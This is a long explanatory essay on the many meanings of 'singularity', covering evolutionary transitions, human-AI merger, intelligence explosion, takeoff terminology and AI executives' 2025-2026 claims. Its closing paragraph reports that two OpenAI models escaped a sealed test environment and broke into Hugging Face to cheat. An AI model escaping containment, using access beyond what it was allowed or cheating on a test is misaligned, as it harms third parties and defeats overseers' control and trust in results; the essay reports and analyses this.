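The experiment with nouns shows that a network can learn from its users, but such a network need not have interests of its own. An ant colony has interests, in the sense biologists use, because colonies that defended themselves and gathered food left more daughter colonies. There is only one internet, and it has no offspring, so competition among internets cannot have shaped it to protect or enlarge itself. Richard Dawkins made the same objection in 1982 to the idea that the earth is a living thing. Engineers could still build goals into a worldwide system, but these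 would begin as the goals of particular people or companies, and calling the system humanity's brain would hide this.

### What biologists require of a new individual

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out a more demanding account in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They saw the history of life as a series of large steps. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, and cells formed animals and plants. These steps have several features in common:

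- Units that once reproduced independently can now do so only as parts of a larger whole.
- The parts divide the labour among themselves.
- Something keeps conflict among the parts low.
- Information passes on in a new way.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, notes that nobody ever claimed every transition had all the features. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use a narrower definition for transitions that create a new individual, requiring the first feature and a near absence of conflict. They treat division of labour as something that usually develops along the way.

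Kinship largely explains why these transitions are rare. Under a rule William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, natural selection favours helping another when rB > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is how much reproduction the recipient gains, and C is how much the helper loses. The cells of an animal descend from one fertilized egg, so r is close to 1 and a skin cell gives up almost nothing by leaving reproduction to others. If a queen ant mates with only one male, her workers are on average as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own young. Between strangers, r is about zero, so each has to benefit from cooperation in some other way.

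The table applies the four features to different groups. The rows for the animal and the ant colony follow West and colleagues and Szathmáry. The other rows are harder to judge.

| Group | Parts reproduce only through the whole | Divided labour | Little conflict | New way of passing on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicellular animal | Yes | Yes, mostly for life | Yes, apart from cancer | Yes: cells also inherit which genes are active |
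| Leaf-cutter ant colony | Yes | Yes, in permanent castes | Yes | Partly: signals and social learning |
| Company | No | Yes, but people change jobs | Partly: pay and contracts align interests | Partly: written records and routines |
| Internet | No | Yes, among machines and users | No: fraud and attacks are common | Yes |
| People with their AI systems | No | Yes, but it keeps changing | No: users and AI companies often want different things | Partly: AI systems absorb and pass on what people have written |

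Companies, the internet and people with their AI systems all divide labour, but none of them has parts that reproduce only through the whole. Szathmáry still includes societies with language in his list of transitions because language was a new way to store and pass on information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that these societies fail the test of reproduction, since people can still reproduce outside the group. West and colleagues find that humans meet neither of their two conditions for a transition.

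Other biologists have tried tests that suit humans better. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes Yohay Carmel's test, which considers the size of societies, how specialized their members are, and whether the members could survive apart. Societies have grown larger and more specialized, and people depend on one another more than ever. But the paper objects that even a society whose members cannot live apart does not produce offspring societies. The objection is the better argument if the claim is that humanity is turning into an organism, though Carmel's test is enough for the narrower claim that people can no longer manage alone.

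The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (2023) observes in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* that a cell belongs to one organ in one body, while a person belongs at once to a family, an employer, a tennis club and a nation, whose boundaries cross. Human societies also mostly spread instead of reproducing. When thousands of colonies reproduce, selection can act on thousands of variations at once, but a single expanding society tests them slowly, one after another. Human specialization is reversible, since a fireman can become a pianist while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Finally, when organisms combine into a new individual, they usually lose some of their own parts. Some worker insects have no ovaries, for example, but a modern human still has everything needed to survive alone in the wild.

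McShea admits that most of this is impressionistic and says which data would test it, such as a map of who deals with whom. The point about reproduction is the strongest because it needs the least measurement. The argument from survival in the wild is weaker because survival there takes skills as well as organs, and most city dwellers no longer have those skills.

### Humans and AI as one organism

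Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, agrees that whole societies are unlikely to become organisms. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a person and an AI system could become a single organism much more easily. His model is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two different microbes. The main problem in such a partnership is getting the two to reproduce together, and Rainey thinks rules imposed from outside could solve it at first.

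His group demonstrated this with bacteria. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which look yellow together. Every two days, they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. After 35 rounds, the wells still held both kinds. In a second set, where the researchers chose which wells to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every well. Neither kind had any tendency to stay with the other, so only the researchers' selection for yellow kept them together.

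For humans, the rule could be a law or a custom that parents copy the contents of their AI devices onto a device for each child. If some pairs of person and device had more children than others, natural selection would act on the pair. Rainey expects the two to become more dependent on each other until the rule is no longer necessary. He relies on mathematical models for this last step, which the work with bacteria did not demonstrate. He also worries that governments or religious groups could use the copying to plant ideas in the next generation.

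One objection is the time required, since the experiment's 35 generations took ten weeks and 35 human generations take about 900 years. A more serious objection is that a company can update every copy of an AI system overnight, which would erase the differences between families that selection needs. A system that spreads from company to customer, instead of from parent to child, also doesn't spread further when its users have children. It could become widespread even if it absorbed people so much that they had fewer. Organisms that live inside a host tend to cooperate best with it when they pass from the host to its young, because only then do they depend on the host's offspring.

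Rainey returned to the subject in a 2025 opinion article with the ecologist Michael Hochberg. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they think the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey accepts that today's large language models do not reproduce. Companies update them and keep them running, so the models can change the conditions under which humans evolve without forming a lineage with them.

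The 2026 paper also suggests a faster route, through companies. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and way of making decisions, the owners could copy the system, hire new staff and have a second company much like the first. The market would then select among lineages of companies, which could take months instead of centuries. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops a similar proposal. Fast-food chains already do something similar when they open new branches from a manual. But employees could still resign, and they would still have children independently of the company. The company would meet the first condition for a new individual only if it, and not its employees, counted as the thing that reproduces.

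Even a successful merger might not benefit both sides. Complex cells arose from a partnership between two microbes. One microbe's line led to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and in humans keeps only 37 genes. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This outcome could look like Kurzweil's merger for a long time, but humans would be unable to leave it, just as mitochondria have long been unable to live outside the cell.

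A composite of this kind would not necessarily be a mind, either. An oak is a single evolutionary individual, but as far as anyone knows it has no thoughts. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) therefore asks what more a human–AI pair would need to think as a single mind.

### A collective intelligence explosion

People and machines could also become far more intelligent as a group without forming an organism. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next jump in intelligence to come from changing combinations of people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. They reject the idea of one machine improving itself until it surpasses everyone. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, and an agent with a hard problem may make copies of itself,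 divide the work among them and combine the results.

They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence happened in this way. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Chollet and Chiang made the same point against Good, but here it supports an intelligence explosion.

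Evans and colleagues also see a society inside individual AI models. In an earlier study, they examined the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and found that it often reads like a conversation among speakers with different views who question and correct one another. Encouraging this style improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason this way. The findings are good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that intelligence has to be social. One person can weigh both sides of a question alone, and all the voices in a model come from the same trained network.

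Their claim that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, and not with the difficulty of the habitat, is also open to question. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but the causes of its rise are less settled than the essay implies.

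Evans and colleagues present their forecast as a continuation of the major evolutionary transitions. But a new individual can form in such a transition only if there is very little conflict among its parts, and they want conflict, because disagreement exposes mistakes and rival powers keep one another in check. They propose that agents fill defined roles, as judges and lawyers do in a court, and that governments use AI systems to audit companies' AI systems. They compare the system they envision to a city, which can know and do more than any of its residents without being an organism.

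The 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes singularity support part of this forecast, since they worked as a group under human direction. But they all worked for one company, which chose the problem. In such a group, many agents may share the reasoning while a single owner decides the group's purpose.

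## How the meanings come apart, and why many researchers dropped the word

People could merge with machines without any runaway growth in intelligence. The other meanings of "singularity" don't imply one another either, but people have often argued about all of them at once. In a 1998 email exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He wrote that he had asked only about Vinge's version to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity", the event itself, and not a concept in Vinge's mind. His reply assumed that there was a single event to ask about. Vinge remarked that discussions of his work had usually drifted to quite different things.

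In the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Hanson collected that year, Nick Bostrom separated three claims, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. If progress became almost vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

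### Three schools and nine meanings

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known attempt to sort the meanings. Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. |
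| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence shoots up to far beyond the human level. |

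Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that progress stays on the same curve after machines surpass people. Nobody can know that if the strong version of the event horizon is right, and it is false if the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, because faster and better designers would make progress faster than the old curve predicts.

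The conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion is milder, and Yudkowsky did not spell it out. Anyone who forecasts a rapid rise in intelligence is already predicting something about the world after superhuman minds appear, so they can't also say that this world is "absolutely" unpredictable. But they could still expect the rise without knowing what the resulting minds would do, just as a chess amateur can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves.

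Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had distinguished three versions of the singularity in the 1990s. By the time of his survey of the mathematical models, he had nine. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists them as follows:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools
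- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also more instability, and ends in a crisis
- an inflection point, at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time

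Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered the last one plausible. Critics nevertheless dismissed the other eight as unphysical because the word suggested it.

The complexity disaster does not require AI. Sandberg's example is a 2007 study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth and innovation rise faster than population. In their equation, such a city grows ever faster until it runs short of resources, then collapses unless an innovation raises the limit. The time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle and β measures how steeply wealth rises with size. If β is 1.2, a city that starts a cycle 32 times as large reaches its next crisis in half the time.

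Superintelligence can also emerge without any acceleration, in what Sandberg calls a "linear takeover". Suppose that on some scale all humans score between 95 and 100, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year. The machines seem hopeless for 95 years, then pass through the whole human range in the next five at the same pace. Sandberg quotes Vinge as saying that computers will be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

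Each meaning also needs its own evidence. Sandberg noted that data on past growth probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to continue an old trend. He found many models of economic growth but a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

### Four possible futures

In principle, an intelligence explosion and a wider transformation of human life could each happen without the other. Four imagined futures, which are not forecasts, can show this.

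In one scenario, AI systems begin to design their own successors. Within two years, the newest are as far beyond the best human AI researcher as that researcher is beyond a beginner. The gains then shrink until improvement almost stops. The systems cost so much to run that their owners use them only for AI research and a few scientific problems. There has been an intelligence explosion, but most people still have the same jobs and live in the same houses.

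The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested something similar in the 1998 comments. He wrote that any singularity meets a "resistive term", meaning breakdowns, power failures and other imperfections. If a few people went beyond everyone else's view, most of humanity would barely notice, and the few would still have to deal with the rest to get anything physical done. Benford did not estimate how large the resistance would be. A future in which most people barely notice becomes harder to believe as the machines become more capable, because it requires either a low limit on what the machines can do or owners who pass up a fortune by not using them.

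**An economy of ordinary minds.** In this scenario, companies build billions of machines that can do any job as well as a typical skilled worker, but no better. Sandberg describes a 1998 model by Hanson in which this makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today, with a doubling time measured in months, partly because factories can make new workers to order. The model does not assume that technology improves faster as the economy speeds up. If output doubled every six months, it would be about a thousand times as large after five years.

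People might not enjoy such rapid growth, because in Hanson's model human wages fall along with the price of computers, and people get richer only if they keep a large enough share of the capital. The world would still be transformed, even without any mind that surpassed the best human ones. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests that people persuaded by charts of past growth may find it hard to imagine an economy that doubles within weeks without minds "much faster and more efficient" than biological ones. Speed and efficiency would be enough, however, and neither requires deeper thoughts. It is doubtful that such an economy would stay like this, since billions of extra researchers might soon find out how to build better minds.

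**Slow enhancement.** For 600 years, parents choose slightly better genes for their children. If each generation takes 30 years and is 10% better than the last at some useful kind of reasoning, the twentieth is nearly seven times as good at it as the first parents were. There is no runaway, because a generation takes 30 years however brilliant the parents are. We might find the last generation incomprehensible, but each generation would understand its own parents and children, and no year would stand out as the turning point. Hanson's main disagreement with Vinge was about this kind of timing.

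**Superhuman mathematics in a familiar world.** AI systems could settle one famous mathematical problem after another while hospitals, construction and law changed at their usual pace. The mathematical progress would resemble that of 2026, when AI systems found the Navier–Stokes singularity and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Slower change elsewhere is easy to imagine because other kinds of work have their own delays: concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, the model building code used by most American states has a new edition every three years, and courts have to give both sides time to answer. The proofs would not amount to an intelligence explosion unless the same systems could also design better AI.

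The table gives the verdict on each meaning.

| Meaning | Runaway that levels off | Economy of ordinary minds | Slow enhancement | Superhuman mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity at a finite date | No | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, for a short time | No | No | Not by itself |
| Prediction barrier | Only for what the machines think | No: people could follow any worker's reasoning | For us, but not for people living through it | No: people can read the proofs |
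| Accelerating change | Only in AI | Yes in output, not necessarily in technology | No | Only in mathematics |
| Change in the organism | No | No | Yes | No |
| Everyday life transformed | No | Yes | Yes, over centuries | No |

These meanings are logically independent, but they can still be related in practice. An intelligence explosion that went far enough would be an obvious possible cause of most of the other changes, but the claim that it would cause them needs its own argument.

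### From superhuman machines to a changed world

Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Many writers infer directly from this that the world would be transformed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, expects AI that develops its own successor to "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". Thorstad, who doubts the whole hypothesis, defines the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history that results from the growth of machine intelligence. These conclusions require three premises that Good's argument does not contain: that the world is held back mainly by a shortage of intelligence, that the results spread quickly, and that institutions do not block them.

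Kevin Kelly attacked the premise about intelligence in a 2008 essay, "Thinkism". According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he argued that some processes, such as the metabolism of cells, take a fixed amount of time, so no amount of thinking can make research on longer healthy lives go faster than those processes allow. If a drug takes ten years to develop and one of those years goes into thinking, instant thought would still leave nine years of development.

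Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, replied that a superior mind would have better insights, break problems into parts and run enormous numbers of experiments at the same time. This is a good answer for research that involves searching through many options, since a laboratory can test a thousand compounds at once, but not for research that is mostly waiting. Finding out whether a treatment still works after ten years takes ten years, unless an earlier sign, such as a blood test, reliably predicts the result. Superhuman researchers might well find such signs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most such bottlenecks couldn't be shortened or avoided, given many times more intellectual labor than civilization has ever spent on any topic. This is a reasonable warning against certainty, but it doesn't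 establish that ways to do so exist. The premise seems close to true for mathematics and much less true for research on aging.

The history of electricity suggests that the benefits of a new technology can take decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Owners had to rebuild their factories around the new motors before they gained much from them. AI should spread faster because software is far quicker to distribute than motors, and an office can begin using a new model on the day it comes out. But reorganizing the office's work around the model takes longer, and people would still have to build any new kind of power station or hospital.

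Institutions can also refuse a technology that works. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, although they could have kept producing electricity. Vinge thought competition would defeat such refusals, and for weapons he may be right. The argument is weaker for planning permission or the licensing of doctors, where a town or a profession can refuse for decades without risking military defeat. Chalmers's condition of "absent defeaters" does not cover these refusals, because it concerns only the creation of more intelligent systems, and a licensing board can restrict how the systems are used without preventing their creation.

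Someone who expects a transformation can reply that superhuman minds would solve all three problems by designing quicker experiments, making products cheap and easy to adopt, and persuading legislators. That may be true, but it depends on how much a given increase in intelligence would change the world, and Good's reasoning provides no way to estimate that.

### The institute that gave up its name

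In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. With Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in 2006. The conference introduced some serious academics to the idea of the singularity. Chalmers says an invitation to speak at the conference in 2009 spurred him to think further about the idea.

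The programs of MIRI's *Singularity Summit* also show the word becoming looser. At the 2007 meeting, Yudkowsky presented his three schools and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". By 2012, the speakers included Steven Pinker on the history of violence and others on personal genomics and viruses.

Kurzweil had meanwhile co-founded Singularity University, which taught business and government leaders about fast-improving technologies. In December 2012 the university bought the Summit, along with the institute's brand and web domain, and planned a larger event that would also cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. In the announcement by Singularity University (2012), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said the meaning of the word had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute began to study self-improving AI.

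The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, mainly because of a commercial agreement to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. It chose a bland replacement partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). The old name had helped attract supporters during twelve years spent largely on building a movement, but it was a handicap now that the institute wanted to hire mathematicians.

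Bostrom dropped the word for intellectual reasons. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up techno-utopian associations. Most of these were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. He also wanted to show that his case did not rest on extrapolating economic growth. In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, the novelist Ramez Naam likewise accepted that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he objected to the word because in mathematics it means something like dividing by zero.

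AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes "singularity" as an inconsistent term that researchers on AI alignment no longer use much. Others have kept it. Chalmers identified a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate one (Good's intelligence explosion), and said he would always mean the moderate one. Keeping to one definition works within a single paper but is harder in public, where readers bring their own. The word remains popular there. Clark's newsletter of May 2026, for example, had "a singularity story" in its title.

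### Takeoff, transformative AI and powerful AI

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI rises to superintelligence. In 2006 Kurzweil was already asking whether it would be hard (sudden) or soft (gradual). People using the term can argue about the speed and shape of the change without agreeing on what follows. The term also leaves the cause open. AISafety.info notes that a hard takeoff does not require AI to improve itself, and that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce large enough leaps before it does.

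But general readers can easily misread "slow" and "fast." Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff and also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would average about 19% a year during those four years, several times today's rate. The word "takeoff" also doesn't specify where the process stops, so it fits both a brief runaway and one that remakes the planet.

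The term "transformative AI" instead classifies AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the term is attractive because some AI systems could transform society without human-level cognitive abilities. The term would cover an economy of AI minds no smarter than people, but not an intelligence explosion that left daily life unchanged.

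The drawback is that the definition includes the three premises without stating them. No test of an AI system can establish that it is transformative, because that depends on how fast people adopt it and what governments allow. The definition also leaves the speed of change largely open, since farming took thousands of years to spread across the world, while the industrial revolution changed Britain in about a century. People also disagree on the size of the change. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some writers meant something on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something far more drastic.

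Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an essay that the website Brothers Judd excerpts, he says he dislikes the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his 2024 definition, which begins with a model more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The model can also work by itself for days or weeks, and its owners can run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. Because the definition lists abilities, people can check at least some of it before the effects arrive.

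The list combines features that the four futures separate. Millions of copies of a good engineer's mind could produce Hanson's boom, while a single mind far beyond any Nobel laureate might not. So when someone predicts that powerful AI will change the world, readers can't easily tell whether the change is supposed to come from better thinking or more of it. The word "powerful" also suggests control over events, but a system with every ability on the list might have none if its owners kept it in a laboratory. Davidson and colleagues avoid both problems by naming each type of explosion after the feedback loops that drive it, such as software or chip production. Their terms are clumsier, but readers can tell from them what is supposed to be improving.

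## Claims that the singularity is under way or already past

Many researchers had given up the word "singularity" by the 2020s, but the heads of AI companies took it up again in 2025 and 2026 to describe the present. They treat the singularity as a period that people can live through. People can check a forecast of a singularity in 2045 by waiting, but a claim that it is already under way is harder to check, because the speaker has to name something that distinguishes life during the singularity from life before it. Kevin Kelly and the statistician Cosma Shalizi had encountered this problem years earlier, from opposite directions.

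### The steep part of the curve

Kelly argued in 2006 that the singularity has always been near and always will be. He said that Kurzweil's chart of milestones points to the present whenever someone draws it, and that ordinary graphs of exponential growth create a similar impression. If a quantity doubles every ten years, the last decade of a hundred-year graph accounts for half the curve's height, so the curve looks flat for most of the century and then seems to shoot upward at the right-hand edge. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, includes drawings by Philip Winston that extend such a curve ten years at a time. At each step, the part that had looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the edge.

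Kelly's argument holds for exponential growth, which looks the same from every date, but fails for hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. For example, the quantity 20/(20 − t) starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 20. An observer in year 10 measures 2, so the reciprocal has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in year 20. An observer in year 15 measures 4, so the reciprocal has fallen to 1/4, and the line again reaches zero in year 20. With real data, if the predicted date moves later each time someone repeats the fit with newer figures, growth is not following the hyperbola.

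Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that the singularity "is not a discrete event", and that the line on his milestone chart can't validly be extended, because its time axis is logarithmic. But he thought the same curve could have different effects at different heights. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic graph, but the second changed how people lived. This is a good answer to Kelly, because a level such as "most people are online" is the same for every observer. However, someone still has to choose the level, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine it.

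Kelly thought his most important point was that people inside a transition cannot perceive it. He retold a friend's story about cave dwellers around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking but cannot get the others to understand what he means. If Kelly is right, nobody alive today can reliably report that the singularity has begun. But people have sometimes recognized a transition while living through it. Friedrich Engels, for example, wrote about an industrial revolution in 1845, while it was still going on.

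### The long nineteenth century

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post on Bactra that he called a "semi-crank pet notion", Shalizi wrote that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that the nineteenth century had brought everything that forecasts of a singularity usually promise: technology that grew too unpredictably to extrapolate, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, an escape from the old limits of distance and time, and the fusion of people with machines. He identified the inhuman intelligences in such forecasts as markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale, keep expanding, and treat the people who make them up as disposable.

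The comparison works best for daily life. In 1860, news took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by steamship, and from 1866 a telegraph cable carried it in minutes. The comparison works less well for minds. A market price can draw on more knowledge than any trader has, but markets changed because people rewrote their rules, not because each market designed a better one. Shalizi says these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so they would not meet Good's or Vinge's criteria. People could also still understand the world of 1918. A visitor from 1750 could have learned in an afternoon what a railway was, much as Vinge's Mark Twain could have learned about the present.

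The end date is also doubtful. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the change into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. This seems more accurate, since most of the world's people still farmed in 1918. There may not even have been a break from earlier trends. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* considers whether the change was part of one long super-exponential trend, in which case Shalizi's singularity would be only a steep part of that trend.

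His post remains a useful check on later claims. People who use "singularity" to mean only that technology is transforming human life very quickly are describing something that has happened before and already has a name.

### Statements by the people who build AI

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23, 2025 | Elon Musk (xAI) | Post on X | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
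| June 10, 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Essay on his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| July 2025 | Musk | Launch of xAI's model Grok 4 | "We're at the beginning of an immense intelligence explosion" |
| February 2026 | Musk | A new social network for AI agents | It is the beginning of "the singularity" |
| May 19, 2026 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Closing words of a Google conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
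| July 25, 2026 | Altman | Relentless podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Musk | Post on X | "We are in the Singularity" |

Musk uses the simplest definition, which the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* gives as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. People still beat the best AI at many important kinds of intellectual work, as Epoch AI found when it tried models on its own staff's work, and this counts against his claim. His statements are also hard to put in order. Windows Central reported that he placed humanity on the horizon of the singularity in February 2025 and at the beginning of an explosion that July. Seven months later, according to Ma (2026) in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, he again announced a beginning. The network's agents post messages to one another, which is novel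 but poor evidence that AI has overtaken people.

Hassabis used the word differently, telling Semafor after the conference that, as he interprets it, the singularity "means the era that we're in". A few days later, in a conversation at Stanford introduced by McDowell (2026), he placed it slightly further off, describing it as the new human era that will surround the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He expects that arrival in about 2030, give or take a year, and thinks people will look back in ten years and realize that they had been standing in the foothills. His claim is therefore a forecast, which will be wrong if such AI has not arrived by the early 2030s.

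Hassabis also predicts ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. "Impact" has no unit, but the predicted speed implies a rough minimum for economic growth. Output per person in Britain about doubled in the century after 1760. Doubling it in a decade would require growth of about 7% a year, several times the current rate in rich countries. If nothing like this happens in the 2030s, Hassabis will have been wrong about the era as well as the technology. He complained at Stanford that economists keep asking where AI is in the GDP figures, but that is a fair question for anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution.

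### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He noted that robots were not walking the streets and that people still died of disease. He expected the change to come in steps small enough to get used to. In a post reproduced by Windows Central (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful ..."*), he said he was proud of one sentence in particular: in relativistic terms, "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

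The event horizon metaphor suits this reading because someone who falls through the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special there. No local measurement would reveal the crossing, because a point is inside the horizon only if light leaving it will never escape. Similarly, saying that humanity is past the horizon is a prediction that there is no way back. Ordinary life in 2025 was therefore evidence neither for nor against Altman's claim.

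The image is less comforting when it includes what happens after the crossing. A traveler could cross the horizon of the black hole at the center of our galaxy gently, but would then reach the singularity within about a minute, whatever they did. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects on similar grounds that Altman is trying to convince people everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

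Turning back depends on what people are willing to do. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus says that we could "perfectly well" shut AI off and that greed is the main reason we don't. Altman could answer, as Vinge would have, that no company or country dares to stop first. That argument would be proved wrong if governments agreed to a halt and kept to it.

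Altman also wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly had made the same observation to argue that the singularity is an illusion, whereas Altman used it to reassure people he believed were already in one. The observation is hard to reconcile with his horizon metaphor, because a smooth exponential has no point to cross.

The essay's claim about AI research is the easiest to check. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took Altman's horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman claimed less. He called the help that researchers were getting from AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code unaided. His claim would be false if AI tools did not speed up AI research, which was still possible in mid-2025. A month after the essay, METR published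 a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI tools. By October 2026, METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which was strong evidence that AI tools did speed up the research. Altman probably made his claim too early, but he was right about where AI research was heading.

It is much harder to say what Altman meant on the podcast in July 2026. Franco Scapin, a data executive quoted in *Un especialista cuestionó la idea de que la IA ya esté en* (Revista Mercado, 2026), points out that the line was one answer in an hour-long interview, given while discussing why Altman still wanted to run OpenAI. *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (Mullick, 2026) takes him to mean the feedback loop between AI and the people who build it. In that case, a return to the pace of 2024 would count against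 him. But Altman gave no definition, and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) observes that if the change is gradual and life still seems normal, people could take each new AI ability as another sign that the moment has come. On that reading, it is hard to think of evidence that would count against the claim.

### Whether AI sustains its own improvement

Days before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat. Many people connected the two events. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape and loss of control would be only part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself going. These models were pursuing a task people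 had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

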